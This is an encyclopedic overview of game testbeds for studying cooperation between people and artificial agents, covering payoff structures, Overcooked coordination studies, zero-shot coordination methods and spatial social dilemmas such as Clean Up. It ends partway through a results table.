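# Game testbeds for cooperation and group norms among people and artificial agents

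## Games, players and payoffs

A game testbed is a game or simulated task with fixed rules and recorded data, in which researchers can compare how different players behave under different conditions. Since about 1950, researchers have used such games to study when people cooperate, how they divide resources and which shared rules they come to follow. Computer scientists now put artificial agents into the same games, sometimes with one another and sometimes with people. Because experimenters set the rules and payoffs, they know how much a player gives up by cooperating, and another laboratory can repeat the same situation with different players. The drawback is that a few minutes of trading tokens with strangers is very different from most situations in which cooperation matters.

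### What a game is

In game theory, a game is a situation in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a river and three bridges. One bridge is safe, rocks fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. A traveller who puts the danger at 10% on the second bridge and 20% on the third faces an ordinary decision, since neither rocks nor cobras respond to anyone's plans. The problem becomes a game if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank. The pursuer will expect the fugitive at the safe bridge, which is a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work that out too, and so on.

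A game is defined by its players, the moves available to each, whether they move at the same time or in turn, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoffs, which are what each player gets from every combination of moves. For people, the payoffs are usually points that the experimenter converts into money. For some artificial agents they are a numerical signal used in training, and for others they may be only a line of text describing the stakes.

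The simplest games fit into a small table. Others run for hundreds of steps in a simulated space, and researchers describe these with a more general model called a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the full definition. At each step, the world is in some state and every player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's expected reward and the probability of each next state. Players often see only part of the state, such as the ground nearby.

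### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The standard prediction of how a game will go is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player could gain by changing only their own move. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a game whose equilibrium is worse for every player than another possible outcome. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

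| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Either way Row does better by defecting, so defection *dominates* cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any numbers create the same dilemma if the temptation to defect alone (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

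Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran the first known experiment with this structure in early 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, to see whether people would find their way to the equilibrium. The colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied in written comments that this did not show defection to be a mistake in a single game, because a hundred linked rounds make a different game, in which players can respond to what the other did before. (The story about prisoners came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who needed a way to explain the game to psychologists.)

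Even with repetition, theory predicts defection if everyone knows which round is the last. In the last round, cooperating can't affect later play, so both players defect. Because that outcome is already settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't play this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put human cooperation at about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and earlier experiments in which 10 to 20% of people still cooperate in the known last round of a repeated one. An equilibrium is therefore best treated as a benchmark for what players would do if they reasoned perfectly and cared only about their own payoffs. Experiments often aim to measure how far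 actual play differs from that benchmark.

### Three ways for interests to meet

The most important feature of a game for what follows is how the players' payoffs relate to one another. In a **common-interest game**, all players receive the same score, so nobody can profit at a partner's expense. Such games can still be hard. Du and colleagues point out that when one agent does something useful while its teammate gets in the way, the shared score doesn't show which of them earned it, so agents that learn from the score may learn the wrong behavior.

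In a **coordination game**, the players need to match their moves, or sometimes to make them differ. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, give the example of driving on the right-hand side of the road. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left, since a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash. The difficulty is getting everyone to settle on the same equilibrium. Only some coordination games are also common-interest games. Two friends, for example, may want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

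A **social dilemma** has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Each player gains by acting selfishly, but they all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

Low scores mean different things in common-interest games and social dilemmas. In a common-interest game, players score poorly because they misunderstood each other or lack some skill, but in a social dilemma, even fully competent players may score poorly because each is pursuing their own interest. Readers therefore need to know which kind of game was used to understand what "cooperation" means in a study.

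### The public goods game in numbers

The social dilemma that researchers most often use for groups is the public goods game. Take four players who each hold 100 tokens. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally among all four, whatever each of them gave. A player's payoff is then

payoff = 100 − own contribution + 0.375 × (sum of all four contributions),

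where 0.375 is 1.5 divided by 4. A player who gives one token gets 0.375 of a token back and so loses 0.625. The other three gain 0.375 each, or 1.125 between them. Giving is a loss to the giver and a gain to the group, at every level of contribution and whatever the others do.

If all four players give everything, the pot of 400 grows to 600 and each player leaves with 150. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 100. If one player holds back while the other three give everything, the pot of 300 grows to 450 and each player receives 112.5. The free-rider, who also kept the original 100, ends with 212.5. Compared with full cooperation, the free-rider gains 62.5, each of the others loses 37.5, and the group's total falls from 600 to 550. A lone contributor does worst, ending with 37.5 while each of the others ends with 137.5.

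The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and 4. Above 4, players would get back more than one token for each token they gave, so selfish players would contribute. Below 1, the pot would shrink, and nobody would have a reason to give.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran the game with these numbers over ten rounds, in groups of three people and one computer-controlled player. Average contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40, as they usually do in repeated play. If everybody gives 40, each player earns 120, so groups at that level collect two-fifths of the possible gain. Participants saw the group's total after each round but not who had given what. Whether the computer-controlled player gave everything or nothing made no significant difference to what the people gave. Mutzner and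 colleagues suggest that showing only the total partly hid that player's behaviour among the contributions of the two other people.

### Kinds of player, kinds of population

The fourth player in that experiment was a **bot**, an agent that follows a short fixed rule written by the experimenter. One version always gave all 100 tokens, one always gave nothing, and one matched the group's average from the previous round. Such crude agents are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what they will do, so a difference in how people respond to two bots must come from the difference in the rules or from what the people believed about their partner. Bots can be used to study how people react to a given behaviour, but not what behaviour a more capable machine would arrive at by itself.

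Researchers train a **learning agent** by reinforcement learning, a process of trial, error and reward. The agent has a policy, a rule that links what it observes to the probability of each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect over time. Because researchers don't specify the strategy, a learning agent can show which behaviour a set of payoffs tends to produce, and whether a change such as a new rule turns free-riders into contributors. Training is more complicated when several agents learn at once, because each faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing. A policy that works with the partners met in training may also fail with others.

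An **LLM agent** is a large language model that reads a description of the rules and the history so far, then replies with its move. It needs no training on the game. Affonso tested 25 such models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, which used the payoffs in the table above, each model played a ten-round game with neutral letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the last round, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been cooperative until then, dropped to zero. Affonso compares these figures with the human rate of 37%, but the comparison is loose because the human rate comes from one-shot games.

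Experiments with LLM agents can show how a particular model behaves in a particular situation, which is useful to know if firms let such models negotiate and buy on their behalf. However, a finding about language models in a social dilemma may not hold for the next version. Cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a similar stretch of releases.

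The make-up of the group also matters. Human-only groups provide the baseline for judging whether machines have changed anything. Agent-only groups are cheap to run in large numbers (Affonso's dataset has 51,906 trials) and are the right design for studying systems in which machines deal mainly with other machines. Neither can replace a mixed group, for three reasons listed by Tsvetkova and colleagues. First, machines act differently from people, so results shift even if nobody knows the machines are there. Second, people treat machines differently from other people, and machines interact with each other. Third, machines can affect people's behaviour indirectly, as when people merely suspect that a machine is present or watch two machines interact. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) gives the example of people whose engagement with a game declines once bots enter it.

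Experimenters can separate some of these effects by varying who the partner is independently of who the participant believes the partner is. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe an experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. They also observe that much of the research pairs one person with one machine. There is less evidence about mixed groups, where a shared rule has to hold among several members, than the amount of research on people and AI would suggest.

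### Placing a testbed

Testbeds differ in more than their players and payoffs. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, reviewed candidate testbeds for Sonalysts, a company that wanted to study military-relevant teamwork. They scored the candidates on eight weighted criteria, such as implementation cost and data collection, and proposed three broader dimensions for sorting testbeds in general.

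They put members' dependence on one another first and consider it probably the most important. In *pooled* work, each member does a separate job and the team's product is the sum, as in a call centre. In *sequential* work, the product moves one way from member to member, as on an assembly line. *Reciprocal* work goes back and forth between neighbours, and in *team* work any member may exchange information or materials with any other. Researchers can measure this interdependence. In an earlier military study, raters who scored tasks for it agreed closely (reliability of 0.80 to 0.96) and gave higher scores to the tasks designed to be more interdependent.

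The other two dimensions are the sophistication of the agents the testbed can accommodate and its relevancy, meaning how directly the task carries over to the setting where someone wants to apply the results. Asiala and colleagues say they found no robust way to measure either, but for relevancy they usefully distinguish physical fidelity (looking like the real task) from psychological fidelity (making the same mental demands). A cartoon kitchen has no physical fidelity as a model of a command post, but it could have some psychological fidelity if it divides attention under time pressure in a similar way. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) uses a coarser scheme of simulations, emulations of real conditions and tests in real settings, which is easier to apply but ignores the distinction between physical and psychological fidelity.

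The public goods game with a bot ranks near the bottom on all three dimensions. Members contribute separately, the bot follows a one-line rule, and the task resembles no particular job. Yet the members' interests conflict as sharply as in any game in this field. The first dimension measures how work flows between members but not what each stands to gain, so any account of a testbed's position on it must also describe the payoffs.

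By contrast, in a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked*, two players fetch onions, put three in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward. The work is sequential or reciprocal, and the artificial player is usually a learning agent whose policy is far more complex than a bot's rule. The game scores a little higher on relevancy at best. A simulated search-and-rescue mission with separate roles for a medic and an engineer would rank well above it.

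Even within this one game, how much the players depend on each other varies with the kitchen's layout. In one kitchen, a counter separates the players, and they must pass things across it to make soup because one can reach the onions and the other the pots. In another, either player could do the whole job alone. For *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 students to play in both kitchens with learning agents. They counted hand-overs, in which one player's action set up the other's and the object ended up in a finished soup. With one of the agents, teams averaged a score of 57 and about 11 hand-overs in the divided kitchen, compared with a score of 76 and fewer than two hand-overs in the open one. Across teams, scores correlated strongly with hand-overs in the divided kitchen (0.81) but only weakly in the open one (0.19). A high score in the open kitchen is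 thus weak evidence of teamwork, since two players can earn it while ignoring each other.

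## Working towards a shared goal with an unfamiliar partner

In a common-interest game, all players share one score, so cooperating means choosing actions that fit what the partner is about to do and that the partner can anticipate. The hard part is predicting the partner, since players are not tempted to act selfishly as they are in the social dilemmas of the next section. Two skilled cooks who both want to serve soup can still block each other's way, or both fetch plates while the pot stands empty. People who often work together avoid this through shared habits, but an artificial agent that works with the public will mostly meet strangers, with whom it has no such habits.

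### The kitchen

Most research on this problem uses a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game because existing environments were not designed to make coordination difficult. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have since used it to study play with new partners.

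The kitchen is a small grid. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stays put, or interacts with the square in front, for example by taking an onion from a dispenser or setting it down on a counter. A cook can carry one object at a time. A soup takes 20 time steps to cook, and serving it earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, each with its own difficulty:

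| Layout | What the players have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to avoid colliding in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who should do which job, as each player is better placed for a different one |
| Coordination Ring | Which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | How to supply each other, as neither can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Whether to carry onions the long way round or pass them over the counter |

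Forced Coordination is the only one of the five layouts in which players must hand things over. In the others, one player can do everything while the partner stands idle. Some researchers therefore choose layouts that demand more collaboration. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), for example, uses only those in which teams of two or three must work together to score highly.

### Why practice with copies fails

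The simplest way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it practises with a copy of itself. Self-play produced agents that beat human experts at Go, although they had never played against a human during training. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why self-play works in competitive games but not in cooperative ones.

In the competitive example, the agent chooses a branch of the game that guarantees it 3 points against the best reply. A mistake by the human opponent helps the agent, raising its score to 7. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points to both players if the human partner also makes the best move. A mistake by the partner hurts the agent, because both players then get 1 point, the worst result available.

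Self-play also produces arbitrary habits. If one copy happens to use the top pot more often, the other earns more by bringing its onions there too, which strengthens the first copy's habit. Eventually neither uses the bottom pot, so the agent gets no practice with a partner who does. Carroll and colleagues saw the consequences in Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents waited for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually moved in a fixed direction during each part of the task, and they kept walking into anyone coming the other way until that person gave way.

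To test a remedy, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. They recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, one within a group of agents, and one with the model of human play. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

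The advantage was smaller than it had been with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Working around a rigid agent in this way raises the team's score, which makes the agent look like a better partner than it is.

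### Preparing for strangers

**Zero-shot coordination** is the ability to work well with a partner never met in training. An easy test is cross-play, which pairs agents trained by the same method in separate runs with different random starting points. If these agents can't work together, they are unlikely to work well with people.

Agents trained by self-play do very badly on this test. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the six layouts of Overcooked V2, a newer version in which scores can fall below zero. Across these layouts, self-play agents averaged 171 with their own copies and −17 with agents from other training runs.

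One way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with varied ones. In fictitious co-play, researchers train several agents separately and save copies of each at early, middle and late stages, which gives a pool of partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then stop training these agents and train a new one with them. But nobody knows how to build a pool that covers everything a stranger might do. In Overcooked V2, fictitious co-play had an average score of only 16 in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired.

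Another repair is to vary the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might do better if a single agent had to cope with many layouts, since habits that suit only one kitchen would no longer work. Jha and colleagues later found that this does help agents play with people. Zhang and colleagues built on that work by combining the two repairs. They trained a pool of partners on randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game. Because that state depends partly on what the partner does, predicting it pushed the agent to learn about partners as well as kitchens.

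Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play short games with this agent and five others in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. The agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it had the highest average score with people. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

Chirra and colleagues instead asked large language models to write programs to play the game. Each model received a description of the game and the goal of working well with independently made partners. It wrote a program, tested it against a copy, and revised it for up to two hours. The finished program plays without calling the model, so it avoids the delays that make LLM agents too slow for real-time cooking. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 185 with their own copies and just over 175 with programs from separate runs. Programs by models from different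 companies also worked well together.

The game may have appeared in these models' training data. Chirra and colleagues tested this and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, though its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. Programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain these results, but the models could still share general assumptions about how to behave in a kitchen, as people do.

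The models' goal also affected the results. When the researchers asked the models to maximise the score with their own copies, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners was wider for the more capable models. More capable models can more easily find private habits as well as ones that strangers can follow, so greater ability doesn't solve the self-play problem on its own.

No people played in these experiments. The closest substitutes were two bots trained on records of human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. With those bots, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.3, about the same as the best earlier method (19.7). The very large gains in Overcooked V2 may therefore overstate how much better these programs would play with people.

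People can also agree on how to play before they start. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written guide to the hints that human Hanabi players use. Claude Fable 5.1's score with a bot that follows the guide rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 the bot scores when paired with itself. For some tasks, telling an agent the team's customs may be easier than training it to work with every possible partner.

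### Working out a partner's strategy during play

A well-prepared agent still has to find out which kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS that does this while the game is running. Its training has three stages:

1. A neural network learns to compress a stretch of another agent's play into eight numbers, from which it can predict that agent's next moves.
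2. An algorithm sorts these compressed descriptions into clusters, each of which represents a type of strategy. In one kitchen, 11 clusters worked best.
3. The network generates partners of each type, and TALENTS practises with them while knowing which type it has.

With a new partner, TALENTS starts by giving every type equal weight. At each step, it lowers the weight of types that would probably have acted differently from the partner. It then plays the response it learned for the type with the highest weight.

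People change their strategy during a game, and a type that has predicted badly for two minutes might have almost no weight left when it suddenly becomes the right one. TALENTS therefore shares out some of the weight at every step:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α / K,

where K is the number of types and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, is the fraction shared. With three types whose weights have reached 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, this step changes them to about 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14. No type can ever fall below 0.13, so a few good predictions are enough to bring it back. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

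They then tested TALENTS with 119 people recruited online, in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. Each person played in one of three layouts (an open kitchen, a hallway or a version of Forced Coordination), with a four-minute game alongside each of three agents in random order. The agents were TALENTS; GAMMA, which had trained with partners generated by a similar network but didn't sort its partner into a type during play; and a best-response agent, trained directly against a fixed pool of partners. The agents could act ten times a second and people manage only three or four actions in that time, so the researchers slowed the agents down.

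Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated it higher for fluency and trust than the best-response agent, but the researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from their statistics, about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings, so the ratings are weaker evidence than they would be with the full number of participants.

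The result also averages over three kitchens, and in tests with artificial partners TALENTS did not score highest in all of them. In the open kitchen, it scored 842, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for the best-response agent. It was weakest in Forced Coordination, the only kitchen where no player can serve soup alone, scoring 57 to the best-response agent's 79. The researchers attribute this to practice with many kinds of partner, including many bad ones. In that kitchen, an agent with a bad partner gets almost no reward to learn from.

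### High scores without cooperation

Most of these comparisons rely on the team's score, which measures how much soup the players made but not how they made it. In the experiment described earlier, with a divided kitchen (Forced Coordination) and an open one (Counter Circuit), Biswas and colleagues based their counts of hand-overs on a formal measure of interdependence.

The measure describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one:

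effects(earlier action) ⊆ preconditions(later action).

Suppose a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up. The two actions form an interdependent pair because the agent could not have picked up the onion otherwise. The pair is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves, without being passed back and forth first. It isn't constructive if the agent puts the onion back and the person picks it up again, or if time runs out before anyone serves the soup.

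The measure can distinguish between teams with the same score. In the open kitchen, COLE and HSP, two of the agents Biswas and colleagues tested, each played with a copy of itself. Both teams scored 120, but the COLE team made about ten constructive hand-overs per game and the HSP team made fewer than two.

When students played with four different agents, score and hand-overs correlated strongly only in the divided kitchen, where cooperation was required. At 20 points a soup, the average results there work out at about four constructive hand-overs per soup with each agent, as expected if three onions and a dish must cross the counter each time. The layout itself ties hand-overs to score, so we can learn little about the agents from the high correlation.

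The open kitchen is more revealing because the agents there could choose whether to work with their partner. Biswas and colleagues counted how often a person did something the agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter, and how often the agent failed to do so. The agents missed 70 to 98% of these opportunities in the open kitchen, compared with 37 to 41% in the divided one. In another test, the researchers paired the agents with a bot that kept placing onions on the counter for them. Two of the four agents never used the bot's onions in a way that led to a soup, and their teams scored nothing.

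An onion may go unused because the person put it down only to free their hands, or because the agent had something more urgent to do, so it doesn't always indicate a failure to cooperate. The measure also misses cooperation that doesn't involve handing over objects, such as stepping aside or keeping to separate halves of the kitchen. Two players who divide the work sensibly can be a good team with few hand-overs.

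Constructive hand-overs can also serve as a training signal. In early experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for them when training three agents. The agents made more hand-overs, but their scores stayed about the same. The researchers haven't yet tested these agents with people, and without higher scores it is unclear whether people would be better off with them.

### What questionnaires and other measures miss

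Researchers often ask participants about the experience as well as recording the score. In the TALENTS study, participants answered five questionnaires after each game. One was the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of questions about workload, such as how mentally demanding or rushed the task was. The others covered fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction.

A low workload is good if the agent makes a person's job easier, but it could also mean that the agent left the person with nothing to do. Trust is similarly ambiguous, because one item covers whether the teammate was reliable and predictable, and an agent that ignores its partner can be very predictable. The coordination questions, such as whether participants had to carry the team, come closer to measuring the division of labour, but the answers are still participants' impressions.

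People's impressions of an agent can be wrong. Biswas and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" on a scale from 1 to 5. In the open kitchen, the average answer was 3.33, significantly above the neutral midpoint, even though the agents left most openings unused. Questionnaires are therefore a poor way to find out what an agent did, though they are a good way to find out whether people would like to work with it again.

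Other measures come from the record of play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), in which 40 people played one-minute games, counts collisions between person and agent per soup delivered. This measure detects agents that get in the way, but an agent that stood in a corner all game would also score very well. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the kitchen between two LLM agents and tells only one of them the recipe, so they have to exchange ingredients and information. It scores an agent separately for asking for help at the right moment and for responding correctly to a request. Separate scores would also be useful in studies with people, because an agent that responds well but never takes the initiative needs different training from one that takes the initiative but responds poorly.

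### Running the experiments in a browser

Studies with people are much harder to set up than studies with agents alone. Researchers need a game that runs fast enough for training, a version people can play online, and a way to match players and record what they do. Many teams have built all of this from scratch. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents two free tools so that teams don't have to. CoGrid is a library for building grid games such as Overcooked and training agents in them. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns a game, from CoGrid or elsewhere, into an online experiment with instructions, waiting rooms, matchmaking and surveys.

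The main technical problem is delay. If every key press has to travel to a central server and back before anything moves, a fast game becomes unplayable on a slow connection. The Multi-User Gymnasium can run the game in each participant's browser instead. When the other player's move is late, the browser predicts it, usually by repeating that player's last move, and continues the game. If the prediction is wrong, the browser returns to the last confirmed moment and replays the steps since then with the correct move, so quickly that the player sees little of it.

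To demonstrate the tools, McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 20 rounds of Cramped Room, either with another person or with a self-play agent. After exclusions, 18 pairs of people and 23 person-agent teams remained. Pairs of people improved steadily over the rounds, while teams with the agent showed no significant change. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever its human partners were learning. Consistent with this, people paired with the agent delivered a growing share of the dishes while the team's total stayed flat. The groups were small and recruited separately, so the comparison is only suggestive. It still shows why experimenters should record who does what over many rounds, since the total from a single game would not have revealed this change.

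The Multi-User Gymnasium doesn't yet let players talk or send messages, so experimenters can use it to study how partners coordinate through their moves, but not how they would coordinate if they could say things like "I'll get the plates".

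## Social dilemmas played out in space and time

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, players cooperate by pressing a button or typing a number. Outside the laboratory, cooperation usually takes longer. A farmer who helps to maintain a shared irrigation canal has to notice that it is silting up, walk there and dig, while the neighbours may be digging, farming or out of sight. Researchers reproduce this in games that look like simple video games, where players move around a small world, see only part of it, and have no single key for cooperating. The cooking game is similar, but in these games each player has a separate score, so a partner who gets in the way may be doing so on purpose.

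### From single choices to policies

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that when a game plays out in space and time, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, not of any single action. A step to the left can belong to a generous plan or a selfish one. Cooperation also comes in degrees, since a player can do a quarter of the digging. And players no longer choose blindly at the same moment, because each can watch what the other is starting to do and react.

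Their definition uses the four payoffs introduced with the prisoner's dilemma: the reward (R), the punishment (P), the temptation (T) and the lone cooperator's "sucker" payoff (S). A two-player table is a social dilemma if

1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
2. R > S, so cooperating together is better than being the only cooperator;
3. 2R > T + S, so the players can't do as well by taking turns to exploit each other;
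4. T > R (*greed*), or P > S (*fear*), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, but the definition also covers two other well-known games that have only one of them. Chicken has only greed, because defecting pays if the other player cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst result for everyone. Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator but does badly if the partner defects.

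In a game that lasts hundreds of steps, researchers can't read these payoffs directly from the rules. Instead, they choose one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, have the policies play each other, and record what each earns on average. R, for example, is what a cooperative policy earns with another cooperative policy. The game is a **sequential social dilemma** if the resulting payoffs satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state. The two sets needn't cover every policy. Researchers can score policies by a measure such as aggressiveness and leave out the ones in the middle.

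Leibo and colleagues studied social dilemmas with a game called Gathering. Two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. The researchers trained learning agents for 40 million steps in different versions of the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for longer. When the researchers treated peaceful policies as cooperation and aggressive ones as defection, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

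Wolfpack has the same kind of payoff table. In this game, two wolves both earn a reward if they are close to the prey when one of them catches it. Yet some simple changes that encouraged cooperation in Gathering discouraged it in Wolfpack. The payoff table alone therefore isn't enough to predict how learning agents will behave, which is a good reason to study the longer games.

### Schelling diagrams

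A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. If the players are interchangeable, however, only the number of cooperators matters. A **Schelling diagram**, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, uses this to reduce the game to two lines. The horizontal axis gives the number of *other* players who cooperate. One line shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and the other what that player earns by defecting.

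*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used these diagrams to extend the definition to any number of players. Let C(k) be the payoff for cooperating when k others cooperate, and D(k) the payoff for defecting. With N players, the game is a social dilemma if C(N − 1) > D(0), C(N − 1) > C(0), and D(k) > C(k) either when k is small (fear) or when k is large (greed).

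Suppose five players share an orchard that produces apples only if someone cleans a nearby river. With invented numbers, the two lines might be:

| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cleaning, C(k) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Payoff for not cleaning, D(k) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

Everyone earns 15 if all five clean and nothing if nobody does. The game involves no fear, since a lone cleaner earns 4 instead of 0, but it does involve greed, since a player whose four companions all clean can earn 20 by staying in the orchard. The lines cross between one and two other cleaners, so the equilibrium has two cleaners. Each of them earns 8 and would drop to 6 by stopping, while each of the other three players earns 12 and would drop to 11 by starting. The group earns 52 in total at this equilibrium, compared with 75 if everyone cleaned.

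In the public goods game, the payoff lines would never cross, because keeping the tokens always earns a player more than giving them. The orchard game leaves more room for partial cooperation and for disagreement over who should clean.

### Clean Up

Clean Up turns this orchard into a playable game. In the version that McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, ran with people, five players share a world of 23 by 16 squares, with an orchard in one part and a river in another. Each apple earns its collector 1 point, worth half a penny. Pollution builds up in the river at random, and apples grow back more slowly as it spreads. When between 30% and 60% of the river is polluted, the chance that an apple regrows at a given step is

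0.067 × (0.6 − polluted share) / 0.3.

The chance of an apple growing is 6.7% at 30% pollution, half that at 45%, and zero at 60%. Players can clear pollution with a water beam, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also fine one another, which takes 4 points from the player who issues the fine and 40 from the player who receives it. Each person sees a window centred on their own character, and some of the map was out of view 94% of the time.

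Players are tempted to keep picking apples while others clean. A player who cleans loses picking time and has to walk back to the orchard to benefit, by which time others may have eaten the new apples. In the public goods game, by contrast, everyone automatically receives an equal share.

McKee and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram from what people did in the game. They counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator. In groups where everyone cooperated, players collected an average of 372 apples each, compared with 110 where nobody did. A lone defector collected 466, so there was greed. A lone cooperator collected 150, more than players in groups with no cooperators, so there was no fear. For people, Clean Up resembles Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. Players chose for themselves how much to clean, so some of these differences could reflect skill,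 but the gaps are large.

### Reputation in human groups

McKee and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in this game when others can tell who is cleaning. They recruited 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, and put them in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes. In seven, every player had a different colour and the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the other seven, all the other players looked the same, and people could see only their own contribution. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one.

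The researchers also built a model of the experiment out of learning agents, with a population of 120 for each condition. An agent's reward was its points from the game plus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average:

penalty = α × (shortfall below the average) + β × (excess above the average),

where at most one of the two terms is above zero. They set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With values in the middle of these ranges, an agent 10 units below the average loses 27 points and an agent 10 units above it loses 1.8. The agents therefore mostly avoid looking lazy, with a slight dislike of doing more than their share. To imitate anonymity, the researchers let agents track only the cleaning that took place within nine squares of them.

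| Group average per episode | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned by the group | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
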